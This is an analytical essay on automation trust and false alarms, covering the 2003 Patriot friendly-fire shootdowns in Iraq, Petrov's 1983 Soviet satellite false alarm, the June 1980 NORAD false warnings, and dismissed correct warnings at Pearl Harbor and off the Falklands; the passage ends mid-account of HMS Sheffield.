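Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with Echo Battery, the battery nearer the front, but left before the shootdown. According to Army sources cited in his *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), Echo's screens showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position. The crew had seen many false tracks by then, but none that looked like this.

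At the command centre, the tactical director gave an order that Hawley quotes as "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries prepared. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system already had a target, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Two interceptors destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

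Standby was a weak safeguard because it only held back the launchers, whereas semi-automatic mode would have required approval for each target. Lifting standby released missiles at whatever the system had already selected. Crews also had to lift it to prepare for a real attack, so the same action prepared the battery and authorised it to fire, although the word "ready" suggested only preparation. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls standby a poor way to prevent automatic engagements. The Army later added a setting that requires an operator's consent to each engagement.

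The order also left no time for the second look that commanders had wanted. Riggs explains that an operator could press a tab to see whether a target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. According to his sources, the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

### What the system had detected

Hawley and Central Command disagree about whether the track was the jet, and they describe the order differently. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and someone violated the procedures for obtaining that status.

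| | Hawley (2017) | Central Command | Riggs's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the track was | A false track caused by interference, with no missile behind it | The F/A-18, which operators took for a missile | The F/A-18, displayed as a ballistic missile |
| The order | Bring the launchers to ready | Bring the battery to launch status | Bring the launchers up to operate |
| Its purpose | To prepare | To intercept a missile quickly | Not given |
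| What released the missiles | Automatic mode | Not explained | An automated launch sequence |

In Hawley's version, the interceptors' seekers were searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18 by accident. The interceptors were PAC-3s, the newer Patriot type, which destroy their targets by direct collision. But in earlier accounts, from 2007 and 2011, Hawley wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version.

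There is some support for interference as a cause. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* says the Army command responsible for air and missile defence in the war thought that the mass of electronic signals on the battlefield could have contributed to the shootdown. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longstanding critic of Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries placed close together might have picked up one another's radar signals, creating false targets that the computers then associated with real aircraft nearby. He also pointed to the interceptors' large course corrections, which would make sense if the system had aimed them at something other than the aircraft.

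The other F/A-18 is evidence for misclassification. Riggs's sources said that the crew of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, saw its label on their screens change from unknown target to ballistic missile. In that case, the system was tracking a real aircraft but mislabeled it. Postol's mechanism could account for both kinds of error, but it is only a hypothesis. None of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators lacked the kind of recording that helped reconstruct the Vincennes shootdown.

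Patriot's classification was wrong in either case, but the remedies differ. Tighter criteria might stop the software from labelling an aircraft as a missile, but would do less about a convincing missile track with no object behind it. Better IFF would not identify such a track either, because nothing would be there to reply.

Central Command found that the matching reports had made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The reports deserved less weight than the operators gave them, because their errors could easily have had a common cause. The command centre's staff had the first battery's report before they designated the track themselves, and both batteries used the same kind of radar and software. If the radars were interfering with one another, adding more of them could even have produced more false agreement.

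### Whether anyone decided to fire

The F/A-18 shootdown still counts as following a wrong output, because the director believed the track enough to prepare for an attack. But if Hawley is right, the launch itself came from confusion about the system's mode. A director who doubted the track but wanted to be prepared in case it was real could have given the same order with the same result. Teaching the director to distrust the classification would not have helped unless he also knew what "ready" would do.

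Central Command's version makes the launch sound more deliberate. According to its summary, the command centre's staff needed to launch quickly, and the Washington Post paraphrased the order as an instruction to fire two missiles. NBC News quotes wording closer to Hawley's. A procedural violation in reaching launch status could mean that the director did not realise what he was setting off, or that he was in a hurry to shoot.

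The mechanism is well supported, because Riggs's sources independently described an order that "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. The claim that the director did not mean to fire rests on Hawley. He is a well-placed source, because in 2004 his team at the Army Research Laboratory read documents from the official inquiries, but he published this account thirteen years later.

Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, and the timing gives him some support. NBC News reported that, according to what Navy officials told White's father, the interceptors destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after White saw them launch. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the board's recommendation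 was apparently not followed.

### Crews that doubted their screens

Other Patriot crews in the same battalion did question what they saw. Alpha Battery had orders to fire at the second F/A-18, according to Riggs's sources, but its officers waited and examined the flight data, and the jet got home. The next day Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft.

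Riggs had witnessed a near miss in Kuwait before the invasion. Soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching what appeared to be an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

Except for the near miss, the accounts of these episodes depend on one reporter's unnamed sources. If the sources are right, the crews' circumstances explain more than any general habit of trusting the system. Alpha was farther to the rear and had more time. Echo's officers had just learned what a convincing false track could do.

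A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Once Riggs's battalion began to see false tracks too, one of its officers reported them daily to higher command. Raytheon's training equipment could not reproduce them, so soldiers had to learn to tell false missiles from real ones while on duty. Nobody warned pilots that Patriot radars were displaying friendly aircraft as missiles.

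### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before 2003. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told him that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. After someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when commanders would accept almost any risk.

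Patriot works lower, in airspace crowded with aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed units in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

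The Army upgraded Patriot from 1988 to intercept ballistic missiles, and crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because these engagements were too fast and complicated for people to control step by step. Hawley accepts that reason, but he objects that the Army took the war as proof that automatic mode worked, became complacent, and then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious, but he says his warnings had no effect.

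The success that inspired this trust was largely an illusion. President George H. W. Bush said in 1991 that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, a congressional investigation concluded the following year that Patriot had downed no more than four of 47. Even a perfect record would have been weak support for the trust crews placed in the system in 2003, because hitting Scuds shows that an interceptor can reach a missile but doesn't test whether the software can tell a missile from a friendly aircraft. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, and these were more relevant than the number of Scuds destroyed.

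Tests had shown a risk of friendly fire years before the 2003 shootdowns. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report of very high rates of friendly fire in trials in the early 1990s. Similar problems appeared in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, and in one of them a Patriot with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s flying together. Hawley's 2007 report adds that software upgrades did not fully fix the misclassifications found in tests, and that operators' training did not include information about them.

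After the war, the Army's board of inquiry criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and training built on "rote drills". According to the lessons-learned briefing, crews' skills in tracking aircraft had decayed because of twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

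Some caution about Hawley's account is sensible, because he describes the Army ignoring his warnings and then proving him right. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar view. It described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas the batteries in Iraq faced about 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile they engaged.

### Trust in the system and the rules of engagement

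Hawley's explanation fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. He attributes both shootdowns to switching to automatic mode and assuming that nothing more was needed. The British summary, however, describes a crew who decided to engage the Tornado and launched the missile, and it does not mention automatic fire. If a person approved that shot, automatic mode did not cause it, though misplaced trust in the classification could have.

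The crew also followed their rules, which complicates that charge further. US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", in line with procedures and rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The RAF board also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but it identified a wider range of causes. Five of its eight contributory factors concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it, including the rules themselves.

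Both findings can be true. The rules let a battery fire at a track that met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which made sense only if those criteria were reliable. A crew could therefore trust Patriot too much just by following the rules. It is harder to show that this crew had an automation bias of their own. Most of what they could see agreed with the machine, and they had little access to evidence against it, apart from the low probability that any given track was hostile.

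Their commanders knew more, including how many friendly aircraft were flying, and at least some of them knew that Patriot was producing false missile tracks. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews needed much more restrictive rules if they could not tell a missile from an aeroplane. Riggs saw no such change in the battalion he accompanied, which could launch without approval from higher command. The Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire, even in self-defence, only after the second shootdown.

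The crew that shot down the Tornado still bears some responsibility, because the rules allowed them to fire but did not require it. Alpha Battery's officers held fire even when ordered to launch, though they had more time and were not facing what looked like a missile aimed at them. Hawley puts most of the blame elsewhere, writing that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

### How many engagements there were

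The best-supported figure is that US Patriot units engaged eleven targets, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft. Hawley gives this total in his 2007 report and his 2011 article. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists the same nine missiles and two aircraft.

CBS News instead counted twelve engagements, three of them with American or allied aircraft. In the extra one, in late March, a US F-16 pilot thought an enemy radar was targeting him and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had left it running automatically while they took cover. The battery did not launch a missile at the F-16, so the incident does not belong in a count of Patriot's engagements, although the system again treated a friendly aircraft as hostile.

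Hawley's 2017 paper makes a different error in describing the shootdowns as two of eleven "ballistic missile engagements". The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so only ten of the eleven were engagements of supposed ballistic missiles. NBC News reported that Central Command officials claimed Patriots had downed at least ten missiles, but both the Army and the Defense Science Board counted nine. NBC also reported that 22 Patriots were fired in the war, but that figure counts interceptors, and a battery can fire more than one at the same target.

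Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association, and Patriot batteries engaged nine of them. Of the other 14, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army implied that at least three more might have been on harmless trajectories, which leaves up to six unexplained. Some of these may have been threats that Patriot failed to engage, so its record against the nine does not show how many missiles it should have engaged.

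A count of engagements also leaves out every false track at which nobody fired. Riggs puts the number of false missile tracks in the hundreds, so crews fired on only a small fraction of them. CBS News reported that the computers usually corrected such mistakes themselves, so the crews' judgment does not explain all the cases in which nobody fired. It is not known how many false tracks lasted long enough to require a human decision.

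## False missile warnings in 1980 and 1983: alarms that people doubted

Some Patriot officers held fire in 2003 because they had already seen false missiles on their screens. Stanislav Petrov had similar grounds for doubt in September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system Oko reported an American attack and he told his superiors the report was false. In June 1980, American commanders had better evidence than Petrov that a missile warning was false, but bomber crews still started their engines and a command aircraft took off.

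### How sunlight came to look like a missile launch

In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), the Russian arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig estimated that radars on Soviet territory could give about ten minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile, because they cannot see past the horizon. A satellite could give about thirty minutes' warning by detecting the missile's exhaust plume.

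Oko's satellites looked across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile's plume would appear against black space. A satellite looking straight down sees the plume against ground and clouds, which also reflect sunlight. Oko's satellites travelled in highly elliptical orbits. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives their altitude as about 600 kilometres at the lowest point and about 39,700 at the highest. Each satellite had a suitable view of the American missile fields for only about six hours a day, so the system needed at least four satellites to watch continuously.

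The view was suitable when the satellite stood low in the sky as seen from the missile. Podvig gives the highest usable angle, α, as

cos α = (R + h₁) / (R + h₂)

where R is the Earth's radius (6,378 kilometres), h₁ is the height of the highest clouds (about 10 kilometres) and h₂ is the height at which the missile's engine burns out. For a burnout at 200 kilometres, α is about 14 degrees. If the satellite stands any higher than that, its line of sight past the missile runs down into the cloud tops.

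The sensors provided a second protection, against reflected sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) infer in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the sensors admitted only narrow bands of infrared light, in which the water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust glow strongly. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight in those bands, so little of the light reflected from low clouds got through the long stretch of air to the satellite.

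High clouds have much less of that air above them. On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. According to Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, it was in line with the Sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile field in Montana. In that alignment, which occurs near the equinox, high clouds could reflect sunlight toward the sensor in a concentrated beam instead of scattering it in all directions. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to suppress reflections, but it made this reflection far stronger. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported one launch after another. Petrov later told TIME that it was "as though a child had been playing with a vanity mirror".

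Forden and colleagues describe reflections off high clouds as a guess at the cause, but later events support it. In 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic, where it could watch the same missile fields from a different angle. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), a Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

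### What Petrov saw and did

Petrov was in charge of the shift at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control centre, about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the word "LAUNCH" lit up. In an interview published in the Los Angeles Times (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, 2015), he remembered his team looking at him in confusion, close to panic. The system soon reported four more launches, and its warning changed to "missile attack".

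The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Operators watching the satellite's pictures did not see a missile. Petrov then told the command centre above his own that the alarm was false. He told one interviewer that he made the call after two minutes. David Hoffman of the Washington Post, who interviewed Petrov, put the decision at less than five minutes after the alert began. Hoffman's interview appears beside a reprint of Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001).

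Accounts disagree about whether Petrov stopped the alarm from reaching Moscow. The Arms Control Association repeats his statement that he defied protocol by refusing to pass it on. But Hoffman reported that an alert had already gone to the General Staff automatically, and Podvig thinks the first alarm probably went up the whole chain of command the same way. If so, Petrov could only tell the people who had received the alarm how credible he thought it was.

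Almost everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, and they are inconsistent. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile article from a Moscow research institute, points out that he sometimes credited the operators watching the pictures with helping him decide, and at other times said he had been under orders not to use their information. The article treats such changes as signs of embellishment, but they could equally be an old man's lapses of memory. Podvig, who is sceptical of the legend, accepts that Petrov assessed the alarm correctly and reported it as false.

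Petrov's superiors did not reward him. According to RFE/RL, they praised him at first and later reprimanded him over paperwork. He believed investigators wanted a scapegoat because admitting the system was faulty would have embarrassed the people who built it.

### Which of his reasons were good evidence

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning was that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He thought such a small launch made no sense as an attack, even if the machine's count was right, because he expected the United States to begin a war with a massive strike. This belief did not depend on the satellite, so a satellite error could not have affected it. But it was an assumption about American plans that he could not check. A small launch might have been an accident or the first part of a larger attack.

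In January 1995, Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American submarine-launched missile. Even one such missile could be alarming because, as Forden and colleagues explain, it could have exploded at high altitude and blinded Russia's radars before the main attack. Podvig writes that Oko's designers did not require it to detect isolated launches, so its count of five missiles in 1983 did not prove that only five had been launched.

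Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely. The Soviet military generally expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis, but parts of the Soviet state feared one without warning. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022), which uses the incident as a case study in how people combine reasoning with intuition, recounts that the KGB had been searching for signs of an American first strike since 1981. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. An officer who shared the KGB's expectations could have read the same five launches as the start of an American first strike.

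The third reason, that the military had rushed Oko into service, was evidence about the system but not about that night's alarm in particular. Of the first 13 Oko satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days, and by 1983 eleven had self-destructed after losing contact with the ground. But a dead satellite leaves a gap in coverage rather than reporting five launches. Oko's software problems and earlier false alarms were more relevant, but they would have made Petrov doubt a genuine alarm just as much.

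How strongly the lack of confirmation from other sensors counted against the alarm depends on the sensor. Oko's satellites carried smaller telescopes that gave operators a wide view of the Earth in visible and infrared light. This view did not depend on the software that had misclassified the reflection, though it did depend on the satellite's position and the Sun. It is uncertain how much the operators could see. Podvig says that the visual check did not confirm the launch, while Chatham House says that poor weather prevented visual verification. If so, the absence of visible missiles proved little. Petrov told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov*, that another group had registered no missiles but was "only a support service".

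When Petrov made his report, the ground radars would have detected nothing even if the attack was real. A missile from Montana would fly for about half an hour, and the radars could pick it up only in the last ten or fifteen minutes. The Soviet Union had built other radars to detect launches beyond the horizon, but they never worked well enough to matter. If the ground radars still detected nothing about a quarter of an hour later, that would be excellent evidence of a false alarm, so someone higher up had a good reason to wait.

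Chatham House also reports that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first. If so, they should have counted against Petrov's judgement. But matching readings are hard to reconcile with the physical explanation, which requires one satellite, the clouds and the Sun to line up exactly. The designers had several satellites watch the same area partly so that sunlight would not cause false readings in all of them at once. Either this detail is mistaken or the matching readings did not come from separate observations.

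Petrov's most specific evidence came from his knowledge of the software. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he was on duty only because a colleague was ill. The console gave the alarm a reliability rating of 3, the highest. According to Chatham House, this made him suspicious, because the system was technically incapable of such certainty in those conditions. Unlike Oko's general record, the rating suggested a fault in this particular alarm. It could not prove that no missiles were flying, and nobody can tell how much of this reasoning Petrov did at the time and how much he did afterwards.

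Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50, so he reported a false alarm with more confidence than he had. If he had been wrong, his report could have left Soviet leaders with several fewer minutes to respond. How much that would have mattered depends on what they would have done with the time.

### Whether he prevented a nuclear war

Petrov saved the world only if his superiors would have believed the alarm had he confirmed it, and if Soviet leaders would have launched before any American warhead arrived, and Podvig doubts both.

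Petrov's centre reported to the command post of the early-warning army. The main command centre of the Air Defence Forces was above that post, and the General Staff was above both. Only the General Staff could start the procedure for retaliation. False alarms reached it fairly regularly, and operators knew the warning system was unreliable. Podvig thinks someone else would probably have recognised this alarm as false if Petrov had not. Hendrickx notes in *EKS*, a history of Russia's warning satellites, that higher levels of command could have called off the alarm when the radars failed to confirm it.

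Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, it could not have launched at once. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the national leadership issued a preliminary command, which opened the communication channels for the order. By Podvig's account, the decision would have involved the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They would then have waited for confirmation, which normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds could not have provided it.

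Soviet planners had considered launching on warning alone but rejected it in favour of what they called a deep second strike, in which the country would absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever weapons survived. They could wait because a small surviving force would be enough to retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would remain and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but the new procedure also relied on detecting the first explosions.

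The Soviet military had doubted such messages before. In January 1978 a commander at a radar site in the Far East showed off his equipment to a visiting party official by running the combat computer in training mode. He had not told his superiors, and a simulated attack from China appeared at every command centre up to the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody started the retaliation procedure. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. These cases support Podvig's view that many people besides Petrov were capable of doubt, though neither happened at a time as tense as the autumn of 1983.

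Other writers rate the danger much higher. Chatham House argues that the false alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation", because mutual distrust was extreme and both arsenals were close to hair-trigger alert. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show how seriously Soviet officials took the threat. In September 1984 the head of the KGB said its most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike". According to a later American intelligence paper, a pre-emptive Soviet attack on NATO in a crisis could not be ruled out. That possibility is the best argument against Podvig, because leaders who had decided to strike first would not have waited for explosions.

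These documents show that Soviet officials were afraid, but not that anyone at the General Staff was inclined to act on this alarm. Chatham House also concedes that the Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack, not on warning. It credits Petrov with preventing the preliminary command, which is also the furthest step Podvig thinks the General Staff could have taken. Chatham House and Podvig disagree mainly about how dangerous that step would have been.

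The preliminary command would also have authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Those conditions made an accidental launch very unlikely, but the command would still have removed a safeguard at a bad moment. American intelligence might also have noticed the Soviet preparations, and the United States might have responded with its own.

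Evidence about the Soviet side is limited. Podvig acknowledges that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are virtually nonexistent, so the lack of any record of the General Staff preparing to act is less reassuring than it might be. His emphasis has also changed. In 1994 he wrote that the Soviet Union had acquired the capability to launch on warning in 1982, and in 2000 he and his co-authors called the 1983 incident "all but disastrous". He now holds that launching on warning was technically possible but that the leadership did not plan to rely on it. The two statements about capability are compatible, but they mean that the world was protected largely by a policy that frightened leaders could have abandoned.

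On balance, the evidence favours Podvig. Petrov was right, and his report helped his superiors reach the correct conclusion sooner. He was one of several obstacles between the false alarm and a launch, and probably not the last. *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* similarly finds that none of the false alarms on either side posed a large danger of accidental war.

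An officer in Petrov's position might matter more today. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks this may be a message to adversaries rather than a change in procedure. If Russia did adopt launch on warning, it would no longer wait for explosions before retaliating, a practice that made the 1983 alarm less dangerous.

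### The American false warnings of June 1980

In the United States, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado received data from every missile-warning satellite and radar. It sent its assessment to centres at the Pentagon, at a backup site in Maryland and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers. These centres also received data directly from some sensors, so their duty officers could compare NORAD's assessment on one display with sensor data on another.

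The officers had recently experienced a false warning. In November 1979 someone at NORAD mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack. American leaders checked the raw satellite data, saw no launches and concluded that the warning was false.

In 1980 the fault was in the link between NORAD and the other centres. NORAD's computers constantly sent a message giving the number of incoming missiles, to show that the circuits were working. A 47-cent computer chip began putting the digit 2 into that number at random. On 28 May, a false warning of 2,020 missiles appeared at SAC for six seconds, and one of 9,000 appeared briefly in Maryland. Nobody called a conference, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

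The next false warning came on 3 June and lasted much longer. The timeline below follows *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), which reconstructs events from declassified documents and a Senate report. Those accounts disagree on some details, so the times (US Eastern) are approximate.

| Time | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | By one account, SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
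| 02:27 | | SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | | NORAD reported all clear |
| 02:29 | SAC: cleared at about this time | SAC told crews to shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 02:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles that had "already impacted" | The Pentagon called a missile display conference, the lowest of three levels |
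| 02:40 | | NORAD assessed the information as false |
| 02:49 | | The Pentagon raised the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally answered that there was no attack |
| 02:57 | | The conference ended |
| 02:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

A second command aircraft, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, taxied into position for an emergency launch, but a senior officer held it on the ground.

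The false missiles reappeared on 6 June, after NORAD had restored its computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and the one in Maryland 2,020. SAC again had crews start their engines within about two minutes. This time the Pentagon ended its conference two minutes later, but SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes more. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, and later changed the message format. The faulty chip explains the figures made up of twos and zeros, but as Podvig notes, it does not really explain the 6 or the 9,000.

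### Precautions against an attack that nobody had detected

The Americans neither fully followed the June warnings nor dismissed them. They took steps to protect bombers and command posts while the evidence indicated that no missiles were coming. If they had believed the displays, the next step would have been a missile attack conference with the president, and nobody called one. If they had dismissed the warnings, as they did on 28 May, the bomber crews would have stayed where they were. Their response is hard to classify as either following the output or departing from it.

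The first order to start engines is easy to defend. A submarine-launched missile could arrive in 15 to 20 minutes, and bombers caught on the runway would be lost. SAC could reverse the order within minutes, and it did so. The Senate report called the order "not an untoward move", and Podvig largely agrees, because starting engines did not by itself risk escalation.

The later steps are harder to justify. According to the Senate report, every command post had decided between 02:39 and 02:49 that the data were wrong. The Pentagon then raised the conference to a higher level, and two minutes later the Pacific aircraft took off. In the report's account, the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous", because NORAD had already reported that there was no attack. The officer may have wanted to end the alert and had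 no simpler way to do it under the procedures. But the higher conference was a poor way to tell everyone there was no threat, because it had consequences of its own, including the launch of airborne command posts.

Podvig concludes that it was "too easy for the checklist to prevail". The officers could see from the sensors that no attack was under way, but they still gave weight to a display of meaningless numbers because their procedures told them what to do when missiles appeared on it. The checklist did not cover a display they distrusted. The repeated reassurances from NORAD fit this explanation well, but Podvig infers it from the sequence of events, which cannot show what the officers were thinking. The procedures also did some good, because they required NORAD's assessment, which was correct, before the alert could go further.

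SAC's behaviour on 6 June is the strongest evidence for his view. Everyone involved knew by then that the system was producing false warnings, but the crews went to their aircraft anyway. SAC ended the alert about three minutes after the false numbers stopped, which suggests that it was still waiting for the display to clear. A real attack could have come while the warning system was broken, but that reasoning would justify staying on alert during almost any malfunction. The Senate investigators had a similar worry, that an enemy might feed in false data to cause confusion. Podvig cites their worry to show how the expectation of attack can distort judgement as well as checklists.

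Petrov had less evidence against his alarm than SAC had against its own, and he did less in response. This was partly because he only had to assess a warning, while SAC had to protect its bombers. The two countries also expected war to start differently. The United States planned for an attack that could come at any minute, so SAC kept bombers ready to leave at once. The Soviet Union expected a crisis first and did not keep its bombers on high alert.

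## Correct warnings that people dismissed

On Oahu in 1941 and off the Falkland Islands in 1982, officers dismissed correct warnings on grounds similar to those that made Petrov doubt a false one. In both cases, sensors had detected real attackers and the officers knew what the reports said, whereas the crew of Vincennes misread their data.

### The radar contact at Opana

On 7 December 1941, the US Army's radar at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu, had been in place for only ten days. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the Army was using the island's six mobile sets just for training, and on Sundays it ran them only from 4 to 7 in the morning. That Sunday two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, still had their set on at 7:02, when it showed a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. These were the 183 aircraft in the first wave of the Japanese attack.

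Even the operators hesitated to report the radar contact. The Monmouth Timeline, a New Jersey history website, cites Elliott's testimony that he suggested calling the information centre at Fort Shafter, and that he and Lockard debated it before Lockard called. The centre's plotters, who marked the stations' reports on a large board, had just left for breakfast. The only officer there was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot who had worked one earlier shift, the previous Wednesday afternoon.

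Tyler told the Roberts Commission, the first official inquiry into the attack, that he remembered Lockard reporting a large number of aircraft (*Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*). According to the Monmouth Timeline, Lockard also said it was the largest flight he had ever seen on the equipment. Tyler thought for a moment, told Lockard not to worry about it, and informed nobody else.

He accepted that the aircraft were there but doubted that they mattered. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* says he took them for a scheduled flight of B-17 bombers from the West Coast, but he told the commission that he had not known of any such flight. He suspected that B-17s were coming in because he had heard a radio station on his way to work in the small hours. He also thought the aircraft might be other friendly craft, and he said the Navy usually kept its movements secret.

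Tyler had guessed correctly that a group of B-17s was due from San Francisco that day. But he did not know how many to expect, so he could not tell whether Lockard's "large number" was too large. Someone at Hickam Field, the bomber base near Honolulu, could presumably have told him, and a call there might have exposed the mismatch.

Tyler told the commission that Lockard called at about 7:20, while the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* gives his estimate as 7:15. DocsTeach's *Radar Plot from Station Opana, Pearl Harbor, Hawaii*, a teaching page, puts the first bombs at 7:55. That left Tyler 35 to 40 minutes to act, but he could have done less in that time than the popular story suggests. The centre had no controller on duty that morning, and he agreed with a commissioner that "there was nothing in readiness". An organised fighter defence was probably impossible, but gun crews could still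 have manned their guns and sailors could have closed their ships' watertight doors.

The radar track would also have been useful after the attack began, because it showed the direction the Japanese had come from. Tyler remembered mentioning the plots to one of the majors who took over, but he did not know whether anyone told the air force which way the raiders had gone.

Distrust of a new system contributed to the failure, but not by affecting Tyler's judgement. The Star-Advertiser cites the writer Thurston Clarke's view that the Sunday hours were short because Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, neither understood radar nor believed in its value. Short's attitude may also help explain why the Army left the centre to Tyler, who replied "I had very little, sir" when a commissioner suggested that he had no conception of his duties.

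### The warning from HMS Glasgow

In May 1982 a British naval force was off the Falklands, preparing to retake the islands from Argentina. Three destroyers, HMS Sheffield, HMS Glasgow and HMS Coventry, formed a screen about 18 miles west of the main body. The carrier HMS Invincible, in the main body, coordinated air defence. Argentina had Super Étendard jets armed with Exocets, sea-skimming missiles that home on ships by radar. The jets flew in below British radar cover and climbed only briefly to search for targets. When they switched on their radars, British ships could detect the transmissions with a passive receiver.

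A minister gave the timings for 4 May in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament. Thirteen minutes before the missile hit Sheffield, Invincible detected a contact about 180 miles away that could have been the Argentine aircraft. The force had seen many spurious radar contacts in the previous few days and had no other sign of an attack, so Invincible's staff judged this one spurious too. Seven minutes later Glasgow picked up the jets' radar transmissions and alerted the force, which gave Sheffield five minutes' warning.

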